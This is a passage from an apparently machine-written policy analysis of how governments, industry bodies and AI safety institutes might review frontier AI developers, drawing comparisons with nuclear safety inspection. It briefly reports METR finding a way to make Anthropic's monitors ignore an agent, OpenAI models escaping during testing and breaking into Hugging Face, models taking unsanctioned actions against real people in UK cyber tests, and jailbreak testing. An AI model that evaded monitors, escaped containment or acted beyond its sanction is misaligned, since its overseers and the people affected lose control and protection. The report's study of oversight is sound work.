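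Plans for federal involvement then stalled because too few officials in the Trump administration backed a draft executive order, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

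The proposed functions, as set out in 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese news report, would take the new body well beyond the Forum:

- It would support safety tests by third parties before companies release their models.
- It would write rules for reporting incidents.
- It would turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards.
- It would set qualifications for the people who audit models and laboratories.

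The companies have also discussed having the authority test models itself, which CAISI currently does for the US government. They have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser and, before that, a venture capitalist, about becoming chief executive.

In late September, the founders hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan found no account of its enforcement powers. The standards would be voluntary, and the companies were still discussing who could join and how to divide the work with existing regulators, according to now財經's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*. The authority would itself decide which models count as frontier models. Without compulsory membership or a penalty for leaving, it would resemble FINRA mainly in how it is organised.

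Meta may stay out, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Chinese developers seem even less likely to join a body that Hassabis conceived as American-led. The authority could follow the nuclear industry's example by starting as a national organisation and later becoming one regional centre of a worldwide association, as INPO did within WANO. Companies elsewhere could then join through their own centre instead of submitting to an American one.

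### Reviews between American and Chinese developers

Musk suggested a more direct arrangement in September 2026, in which American and Chinese labs would review each other's models. The labs could begin before the two governments had finished their own talks on AI, unless either government forbade it. This would also avoid the problem of friendly evaluators, because Chinese competitors would have a strong motive to find faults in an American model.

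The same rivalry would make the results hard to trust. A reviewer might exaggerate a flaw to embarrass a competitor, or keep quiet about one that its own government could exploit. Either side could reduce the risk by letting the other test a finished model through a controlled connection, without access to its weights or training methods. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that such tests would miss a lot, because the weaknesses METR's employee found were in the company's internal monitoring.

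An industry body might work better if it included independent evaluators as well as AI developers. Ross Gruetzemacher, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed an international consortium of this kind in 2023. They were concerned that there were too few kinds of evaluator, that evaluators divided the work badly, and that some had the wrong incentives. A consortium could coordinate tests and help developers agree on how to respond to dangerous results. It could also choose a team to review a Chinese model that was not made up of the developer's American competitors. Companies would still have to agree to join, and the consortium was proposed when far less money depended on these models.

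### Antitrust law

Competing companies that agree on safety rules may be breaking competition law. Plaintiffs have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

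A review scheme needs much less legal protection than a slowdown. When competitors simply agree to restrict output, American courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its merits. They judge many other kinds of cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing whether an arrangement does competition more good than harm. An agreement to admit inspectors does not restrict what a company can sell. The legal risk would grow if the body could delay a rival's release or expel a company whose customers insisted on membership.

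Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the enforcement agencies would help. They were asked about slowing or coordinating releases, so their answers apply only indirectly to reviews. One thought a standard-setting organisation might work within existing law. Others suggested asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it states whether it would challenge a planned arrangement.

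Another contributor warned against asking regulators to trade competition for safety, and cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The court refused to let an engineers' association defend a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure. Under this precedent, a body that only reviewed companies and reported its findings would face less legal risk than one that controlled releases. INPO has managed without the power to close a plant, so an AI industry body might not need the power to block releases.

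### Incumbents and newcomers

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust protection together. The same suspicion applies to a standards body designed by three market leaders. Google could afford a long audit far more easily than a small company could, and the founders could write rules that suited their existing practices. One of the Chamber's contributors noted that industries have a long history of using safety as cover for standards that shut out competitors.

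Hassabis's independent board would help with this, as would fees that rise with a company's size and a right of appeal to someone outside the industry. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules, but the current plan for AI has no equivalent reviewer.

New companies may also decline to join. INPO is having this trouble with reactor startups. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Another hoped to join in 2026, while an adviser to a third thought it too early to commit. Most of these companies have not built a reactor or seen INPO's benefits for themselves. A new AI developer could take the same view and still release a powerful model within months, much sooner than a startup could build a reactor to inspect.

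### Letting competitors see inside

INPO's method depends on borrowing staff from other utilities, some of which compete. Reliabilityweb describes an Exelon employee who, with his managers' full support, spent a week advising the operations department at River Bend, a Louisiana plant owned by Exelon's competitor Entergy. Exelon could do this because better operations at River Bend would not take much business away from it.

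AI companies have more to lose from peer review than nuclear operators do, because an engineer who learned how a competitor trains its models might be unable to forget it on returning to work. An industry body could avoid this by using permanent staff or accredited independent auditors and sharing only the safety lessons. The planned authority's interest in auditors' qualifications suggests a move toward this approach. But a body set up this way would lose some of the peer pressure that makes INPO effective, and it would have to recruit from the same small pool as METR.

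### A body without a regulator behind it

The Deepwater Horizon commission considered whether oil companies could copy INPO and gave three reasons for thinking they could, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. One bad operator could ruin the whole industry's reputation, every operator needed the government's permission to work, and officials could never match the industry's own expertise.

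Like nuclear operators, AI developers have technical expertise and, to some extent, a shared reputation. The escape of OpenAI's models in July alarmed the company's competitors and critics, and helped prompt Amodei's September proposals. But customers who lose faith in one AI company can easily move to another, so a company might gain business from a competitor's accident. The law also does not make AI developers share the cost of one another's accidents, whereas the Price-Anderson Act does this for nuclear operators.

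The second reason does not apply in the United States, where developers have no licence at stake. If an AI industry body wrote a letter like Pate's, it would have no regulator to send it to that could keep the models switched off. Large customers might partly fill that role by refusing to buy from developers that lack a recent review. Insurers could also fill part of it, but a developer with no legal duty to insure could drop its policy.

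Industry bodies can also weaken the public oversight they depend on. At the NRC's conference, Nieh cited INPO's work and the high performance of American plants as reasons for confidence in changes to the agency's oversight. Camacho reports that these changes include fewer inspections. Legislators could similarly treat a new AI authority as a reason not to pass a law.

The authority's supporters can reply that the companies wanted federal oversight first and turned to self-regulation when the executive order stalled. Waiting for federal oversight would leave even the willing companies without common standards. Congress could later make membership compulsory and put an agency in charge of the authority, much as the NRC now relies on INPO to oversee training programmes at nuclear plants. Until then, the founders could give the authority some of INPO's force by agreeing in advance that serious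 unresolved findings would go to each company's board, its insurers and a named government agency.

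## The case for the home government

Of the possible sponsors, the home government comes closest to the nuclear pattern. At Seabrook, the US government made the request, the IAEA sent the team and the plant's private owner let it in. Only a home government can both order a developer to admit reviewers and let foreigners into the country to carry out the review. An industry body can expel a member that refuses a review, but it cannot issue a visa or give a foreign engineer legal permission to see sensitive technology.

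The United States already uses both powers in its nuclear industry. Under an agreement in force since 1980, IAEA inspectors may check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material from American civil plants. The government lists the eligible plants, excluding any with direct significance for national security, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. NRC rules require the owner of a chosen plant to let the inspectors in. Foreign inspectors can therefore enter a private company's plant without its invitation, because its government has agreed. These inspectors count material and do not judge safety, but a government could open an AI company to a foreign safety team in the same way, with one international agreement and one domestic rule.

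A legal duty would also reduce the disadvantage of volunteering that Charnock and colleagues described, because every developer in the jurisdiction would face the same demand. Companies that obey a law also face less risk of antitrust suits than competitors who design an inspection scheme together.

The US government has not yet used its powers this way. It has tested models and asked companies to hire auditors, mostly under voluntary arrangements, and has kept this work largely within the US.

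### CAISI's agreements and Executive Order 14409

In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of an executive order by President Biden, signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and kept the agreements. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan.

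The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after their public release and carry out related research. They cover models more than the companies that build them, so CAISI would probably miss faults like those METR found in Anthropic's internal monitoring.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Its director, Chris Fall, took over after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job within four days. Civil servants do not depend on a developer's fees, but politicians can replace them, which might make a foreign government hesitate to rely on their findings.

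On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave national security agencies a larger role. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the agencies develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", critical infrastructure firms that receive it early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

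The Federation objects to this double role because nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. It would bring in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. The change would make the tests more independent but no more international, because a foreign reviewer without an American security clearance could not learn the threshold or check whether a model had crossed it.

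The order gave officials 60 days to write a framework for these reviews. On 4 August, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to discuss a draft, which the White House did not plan to publish, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Only companies that might take part would know the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

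The order states that the framework is not a licensing or preclearance requirement. Companies may doubt how voluntary it is, because in June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market until the company strengthened their security. LawAI, a legal research organisation, called the powers behind that decision ad hoc and potentially questionable, and pointed out that Anthropic had no due process. The episode shows that an American administration can put heavy pressure on a developer, and why a company might prefer a written law to an informal request.

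### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's new official term for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI and Zuckerberg for Meta. The other three were Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

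- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

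Some news reports say that the companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". That is the heading on the text of the agreement publicly known as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the Joint Commitment as the title of the signed text and quotes its statement that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, quotes the same sentence from the accord. The signatories, the date and the four layers also match.

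Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes him praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and saying it is very hard for somebody to come in and "get into these models". Under the accord, each company finds its own auditor. The government encourages developers to invite reviewers but does not act as sponsor. The clause on auditors does not mention nationality, so a company could choose a foreign firm.

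The White House has since added some pressure. Its SI (super intelligence) Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The deadline makes delay more awkward, although each company still decides whom to hire.

Two weeks before the accord, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders, welcoming the developers' voluntary openness but warning that it would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The groups wanted mandatory, independent audits and binding standards written by the government. Amodei himself called the accord only "a start", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the accord as proof that the companies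 were accepting responsibility.

### Proposals for a federal law

Members of Congress have proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft. None has become law. By late September, Trump still opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson was calling an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete.

| Proposal | Who would review | How reviewers would get in | Who could stop a release |
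|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations, under licence from the Commerce Department in the July version | The largest developers would have a duty to undergo verification | The federal government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before a release | The federal government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | The evaluators would work inside the companies | The Commerce secretary |
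| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | Developers would have a duty to undergo assessment | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitioned it |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan draft in June, and Representative Lori Trahan now leads a revised version. The July bill combined outside verification with reporting duties. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), developers would publish a report on each new frontier model and tell a Commerce official about critical safety incidents. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so a verifier could find a weakness without being able to say the company had broken a federal rule.

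Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In September he had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and wanted a law to require them everywhere (Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill would require a licence for advanced models, which Hashim and colleagues see as formalising what the administration already does. A developer that turned reviewers away would risk losing permission to release its model, much as a reactor operator risks its licence by defying the NRC.

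The SAFE AI Act would give reviewers the strongest right of entry. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and have since released a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models both before developers used them internally and before they sold them. A review timed to a public release could come too late, since the models in July's incident at OpenAI escaped during testing. CAISI could also require limits on how fast a developer's models improve. The bill would also create civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, by which time the leading developers will probably have replaced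 their models more than once.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would make reviews compulsory but weak. Evaluators would need no licence, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits, as Hashim reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to make its own case to a federal court, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order might do to the developer and its users. The bill is an odd proposal from the company that has given outside evaluators the most access. Hashim thinks Anthropic is protecting itself against an administration that has already singled it out. Anthropic later said it would revise the draft's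 wording on overriding state laws.

Congress would also have to decide whether the government should carry out reviews itself or license others to do so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) addresses this question in response to an OpenAI framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. The Institute suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers. That seems right for a domestic system, but licensed organisations may be easier to work with in an international one, since a government can license a foreign body more readily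 than it can make foreigners federal officials.

None of the proposals appears to offer much to foreign reviewers. Neither the SAFE AI Act's sponsors nor Hashim and colleagues, in their comparison of the three bills, mention a role for international teams. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act did include a title on research, development and international cooperation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists international standards among the draft's subjects. Shared standards would help a future review team but would not give it access to developers. The simplest addition to any of these bills would be a clause allowing the Commerce Department to admit foreign reviewers, either as licensed verifiers or as guests of its own evaluators.

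### California's SB 53

California already has a frontier AI law, and many of the leading American developers have their headquarters there. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its most demanding requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

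A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and how it uses third parties to do so. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

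SB 53 gives no one the right to enter a company, and a developer can comply by stating that it used no outside evaluators. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 still helps foreign governments, who can read the published frameworks and compare a company's promises with what a visiting team finds. The three congressional bills would leave stronger state laws in place, but Anthropic's draft would override SB 53.

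### China's access to its own developers

The Chinese government already has a broad right to examine its developers. Rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require a company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. If officials inspect the service, the company must give them technical help and explain where its training data came from, how it labelled the data and how its algorithms work.

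These inspections differ from METR's safety reviews. The technical standard for the assessments, issued in 2024, covers 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". The rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, which might include its most capable internal ones. The state has other ways to gain access to those models. The National Intelligence Law of 2017, for instance, obliges organisations to support intelligence work, and a Chinese developer would find it hard to refuse its own government.

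China does not appear to have offered foreign reviewers anything comparable. Inspectors under the 2023 rules must keep trade secrets confidential, so a foreign team would need separate approval from Beijing. Outsiders can still examine many Chinese models because their developers publish the weights, and CAISI has published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. But the weights do not show how a company monitors its AI agents or what it is training next.

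If Beijing did invite a team, the company's consent would be almost a formality. The visit would be easy to arrange but harder to learn from. OSART teams rely on staff to speak openly, and engineers who knew officials had ordered the visit might say as little as they could.

### Would a government invite its rivals?

A government that sees AI as a race has reason to keep foreign reviewers away from its leading companies. They might take home a training method or a way around a model's safeguards, or publish a finding that drives away the company's customers abroad. Basu reports that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, so he seems unlikely to ask a Chinese engineer to inspect OpenAI.

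However, governments with similar motives have issued such invitations in nuclear power. In 1988, during the Cold War, the Soviet Union hosted its first OSART mission at the Rovno plant in Ukraine. China invited an international team to review its nuclear regulator in 2010, and a Chinese expert inspected Seabrook the following year. West Germany, Japan and other countries feared that inspections under the planned Non-Proliferation Treaty would expose their industrial secrets and put them at a commercial disadvantage. President Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civil plants to the same inspections, which led to the American agreement to admit IAEA inspectors.

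These examples show that rivalry alone does not rule out an invitation, but each government had something to gain. The Soviet Union needed to restore confidence in its reactors after Chernobyl, and Johnson wanted other countries to sign the treaty. Both also limited the access they offered. Johnson's offer excluded plants with direct national security significance, an OSART mission leaves out reactor design and security, and neither invitation extended to weapons laboratories.

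A frontier AI developer is harder to divide in this way, because the model that writes software for a bank may also be able to break into a foreign ministry. A government could still let a foreign team examine how the company monitors its agents, handles incidents and decides on releases, while withholding the model's architecture and the results of classified cyber tests. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that such a review could be worthwhile, since METR usually does not see the architecture either. The division would be imperfect, because even a review this limited could produce findings useful to a hostile intelligence service. METR's most striking discovery, for example, was a way to make Anthropic's monitors ignore an agent. The first foreign reviewers would therefore probably come from close allies.

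The United States would have more reason to admit Chinese reviewers if American reviewers could enter Chinese companies in return. The White House could offer such an exchange in its talks with Beijing, but nothing in its response to this year's accidents suggests that it will. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the administration worked on a secret framework and then asked American companies to police themselves. Chernobyl led the Soviet government to let foreigners in, but that accident was far deadlier, and its fallout had already crossed the border.

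A home government may also favour some of its companies over others. Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" to Trump's supporters, so Anthropic might reasonably suspect that a government review was a form of punishment. A company on good terms with the White House might receive a gentler review. The government could request the review and let an outside body choose the reviewers, as with an OSART mission. It would lose some control, but the company and foreign readers would have more reason to trust the report.

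## The case for AI safety institutes

None of the American bills would bring in foreign reviewers, but the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, already tests American AI models before their release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given it access voluntarily. No industry body or treaty secretariat has a comparable record with frontier models.

UK AISI also has the staff for the work, with more than 100 technical employees, including former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whereas METR has six people inside Anthropic. The British government pays UK AISI's staff, and the latest Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing and cyber security.

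As part of a government, the institute can handle classified material, which most private evaluators cannot. This access matters for testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, because the most realistic tests may draw on secret information. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

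The institute can also work abroad without a treaty, which would take far longer to negotiate. In 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco and a partnership with its Canadian counterpart (UK AISI, *Fourth progress report*, 2024). In May 2026 it agreed to share research findings with the Australian institute.

### What developers share and what the institute publishes

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute receives recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The companies agree to this although no statute requires it, and in return the institute's specialists attack the models' safeguards and tell the developers how they got through. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri,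 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

Some of the access goes beyond using a finished model. In September 2025 the institute described "deep system access" from developers (Whittaker, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*). That December, Google DeepMind (2025) promised to share proprietary models, data and ideas for joint research, including research on how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

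The institute's main public product is a regular report on trends in frontier AI. One report found that testers needed several hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier generation of models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the improvement at roughly 40-fold and adds that the report is not meant to make policy recommendations. Such figures help track the industry's progress, but they don't show whether a particular company keeps its safety promises.

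### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024, UK AISI tested two models with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), now CAISI. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers a model that Anthropic released that October, and their December report covers OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The word "joint" somewhat overstates how closely the US and UK teams worked together. On the Anthropic model they ran "separate but complementary tests" of biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The testers built the model into agents, which can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. They had to do their testing before the release date, and the report on OpenAI's o1 includes a section on the limitations of its results. The tests covered what each model could do and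 how well its safeguards worked, but not how Anthropic or OpenAI ran its laboratories.

Even so, these tests are frontier AI's closest equivalent to the Seabrook mission. Foreign officials examined a private American company's product, the company cooperated, and the home government showed its consent by taking part. The British institute and CAISI kept working with the same companies afterwards, and in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported voluntary collaborations with the two institutes to strengthen their models' safeguards.

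### The White House request of September 2026

The arrangement broke down briefly when the American government changed its mind. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. An official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, and added, "Because they’re American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

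Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1 from the institute, releasing it only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that it was the second model in a month that the company had not submitted. By 11 October the US administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report repeated in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with the developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

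British testers waited seventeen days for Mythos 5.1, and American organisations were using it in the meantime. The request seems to have worked without a new law or formal order. If an informal request can interrupt the best-established foreign testing programme, a less experienced foreign sponsor should expect no better treatment.

The White House objected to the order of testing but, according to its official, did not want to end British testing altogether. The two governments could agree on the order in writing. For example, the United States could keep the right to test first but lose it after a fixed number of days, so that a slow American review could not delay a British one indefinitely. This would be a much smaller concession than opening a company to inspectors, and the United States has already accepted most of it in practice.

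### Britain's cyber security bill

Legislation may eventually support the institute. In October 2026 the British government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, interprets it as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. A developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

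Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment more narrowly, as a way to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and consultation would follow. The two accounts may be compatible, since ministers could take a broad power and use it modestly at first.

The institute's powers have not changed. On 30 November the government was still promising to pass the bill. Earlier that month the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in British AI policy. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, pointed out that the institute is not a regulator and that firms in the United States and China, which are outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

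A statute would help most with companies that have staff or valuable customers in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American. Anthropic could respond to an unwelcome inspection by releasing its next model in Britain late or not at all. Smith cites GovAI research finding that developers already delay or withhold 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, so a late or withheld release would hurt its companies.

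The lack of authority matters less if the aim is a review on the OSART model, which ends only in recommendations. But an OSART team gives its recommendations to a country whose regulator can act on them. The British institute reports to a government that cannot make Anthropic change anything in California, and the American government, which might be able to, has no duty to read the findings.

### From testing models to reviewing companies

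The institute has mostly tested models, and such tests would probably miss faults like those METR found in Anthropic's internal monitoring. To review a developer properly, the institute would have to interview staff, read internal documents and watch how the company responds to incidents.

The British government seems to want a move in this direction. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) offers AI companies the institute's help with independent evaluation and offers other countries access to its expertise. The institute is also due to publish proposals for international standards before a G20 meeting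 in Miami, and Britain takes over the group's presidency in 2027. Agreed standards would give a review team the criteria it now lacks.

But embedding British officials at Anthropic is a bigger request than letting them test a model. Anthropic would be giving laptops and internal permissions to employees of a foreign government, and officials in Washington who worried about a few weeks of early testing would presumably worry more about that. The institute could start by sending two or three people to join a CAISI or METR team, and agree on what they may take home. The institute's San Francisco office would make a long stay easier.

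Developers might also question the safety of the institute's own work. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. This is awkward for a body that would judge how others contain their models. But the institute reported the failure itself and changed its procedures, as a reviewer would want a developer to do. OpenAI and Meta had similar accidents the same summer, so neither is well placed to refuse a visit on these grounds.

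The institute warned Burnham in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A review team could therefore check whether a company uses the best available methods, but could not certify that its models are safe.

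### The international network

A review by one country's institute can raise suspicion that it serves that country's interests. An existing forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), might share the task. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator.

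Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have practised testing together. In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams gave Meta's Llama-3.1 405B the same sets of questions, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. The teams met every week and wrote down choices that could change the results, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers. The network also ran the tests on two software platforms to see how well the platforms worked together.

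Later exercises had more participants and harder subjects. Singapore, Japan and Britain led two of them. One tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages (NAAIMES, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The other, on AI agents, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security (NAAIMES, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The list of participants in the language exercise does not include the United States, where most of the network's obvious candidates for review have their headquarters.

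This work aimed to make tests comparable and required very little from developers. Meta had published Llama's weights, so the teams in the first exercise could test the model without Meta's permission. UK AISI (2026) describes the network's purpose as advancing the science of evaluation, and the network's stated aims do not include inspecting companies.

So the network could not readily send a team to a developer in its own name. It would need someone to sign an agreement with the company, a rule for choosing reviewers and a decision about which members see the report. As coordinator, Britain could sign for a mixed team and invite other members to nominate people. This would be much like an OSART mission, with the British institute in the IAEA's place. It would not need a treaty, but in practice it would need the agreement of the United States, which is a member and the home government of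 the companies concerned. The EU's AI Office, which has legal powers over some developers, might add some pressure.

Sharing the report could be difficult even among members of the network. The amendments to Britain's cyber bill would limit the sharing of information abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, Telecompaper reports. If ministers applied the same limit to findings about AI developers, Britain could not share the full report with Japan, Kenya, South Korea or Singapore, even if they had helped to carry out the review. China is outside both the network and the permitted group.

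### Changes of mandate

Governments can also change their institutes' purpose. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and CAISI and the network have dropped "safety" from their names too. A developer that agreed to a safety review might find a few years later that its reviewers were mainly interested in espionage and hacking, or in helping industry.

The British institute kept testing models before release through a change of government and a change of name. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, founded it, and Burnham, who leads a Labour government, credited him for it in front of MPs. Parliament could protect the institute further by writing its duties into law and letting it publish findings without a minister's approval.

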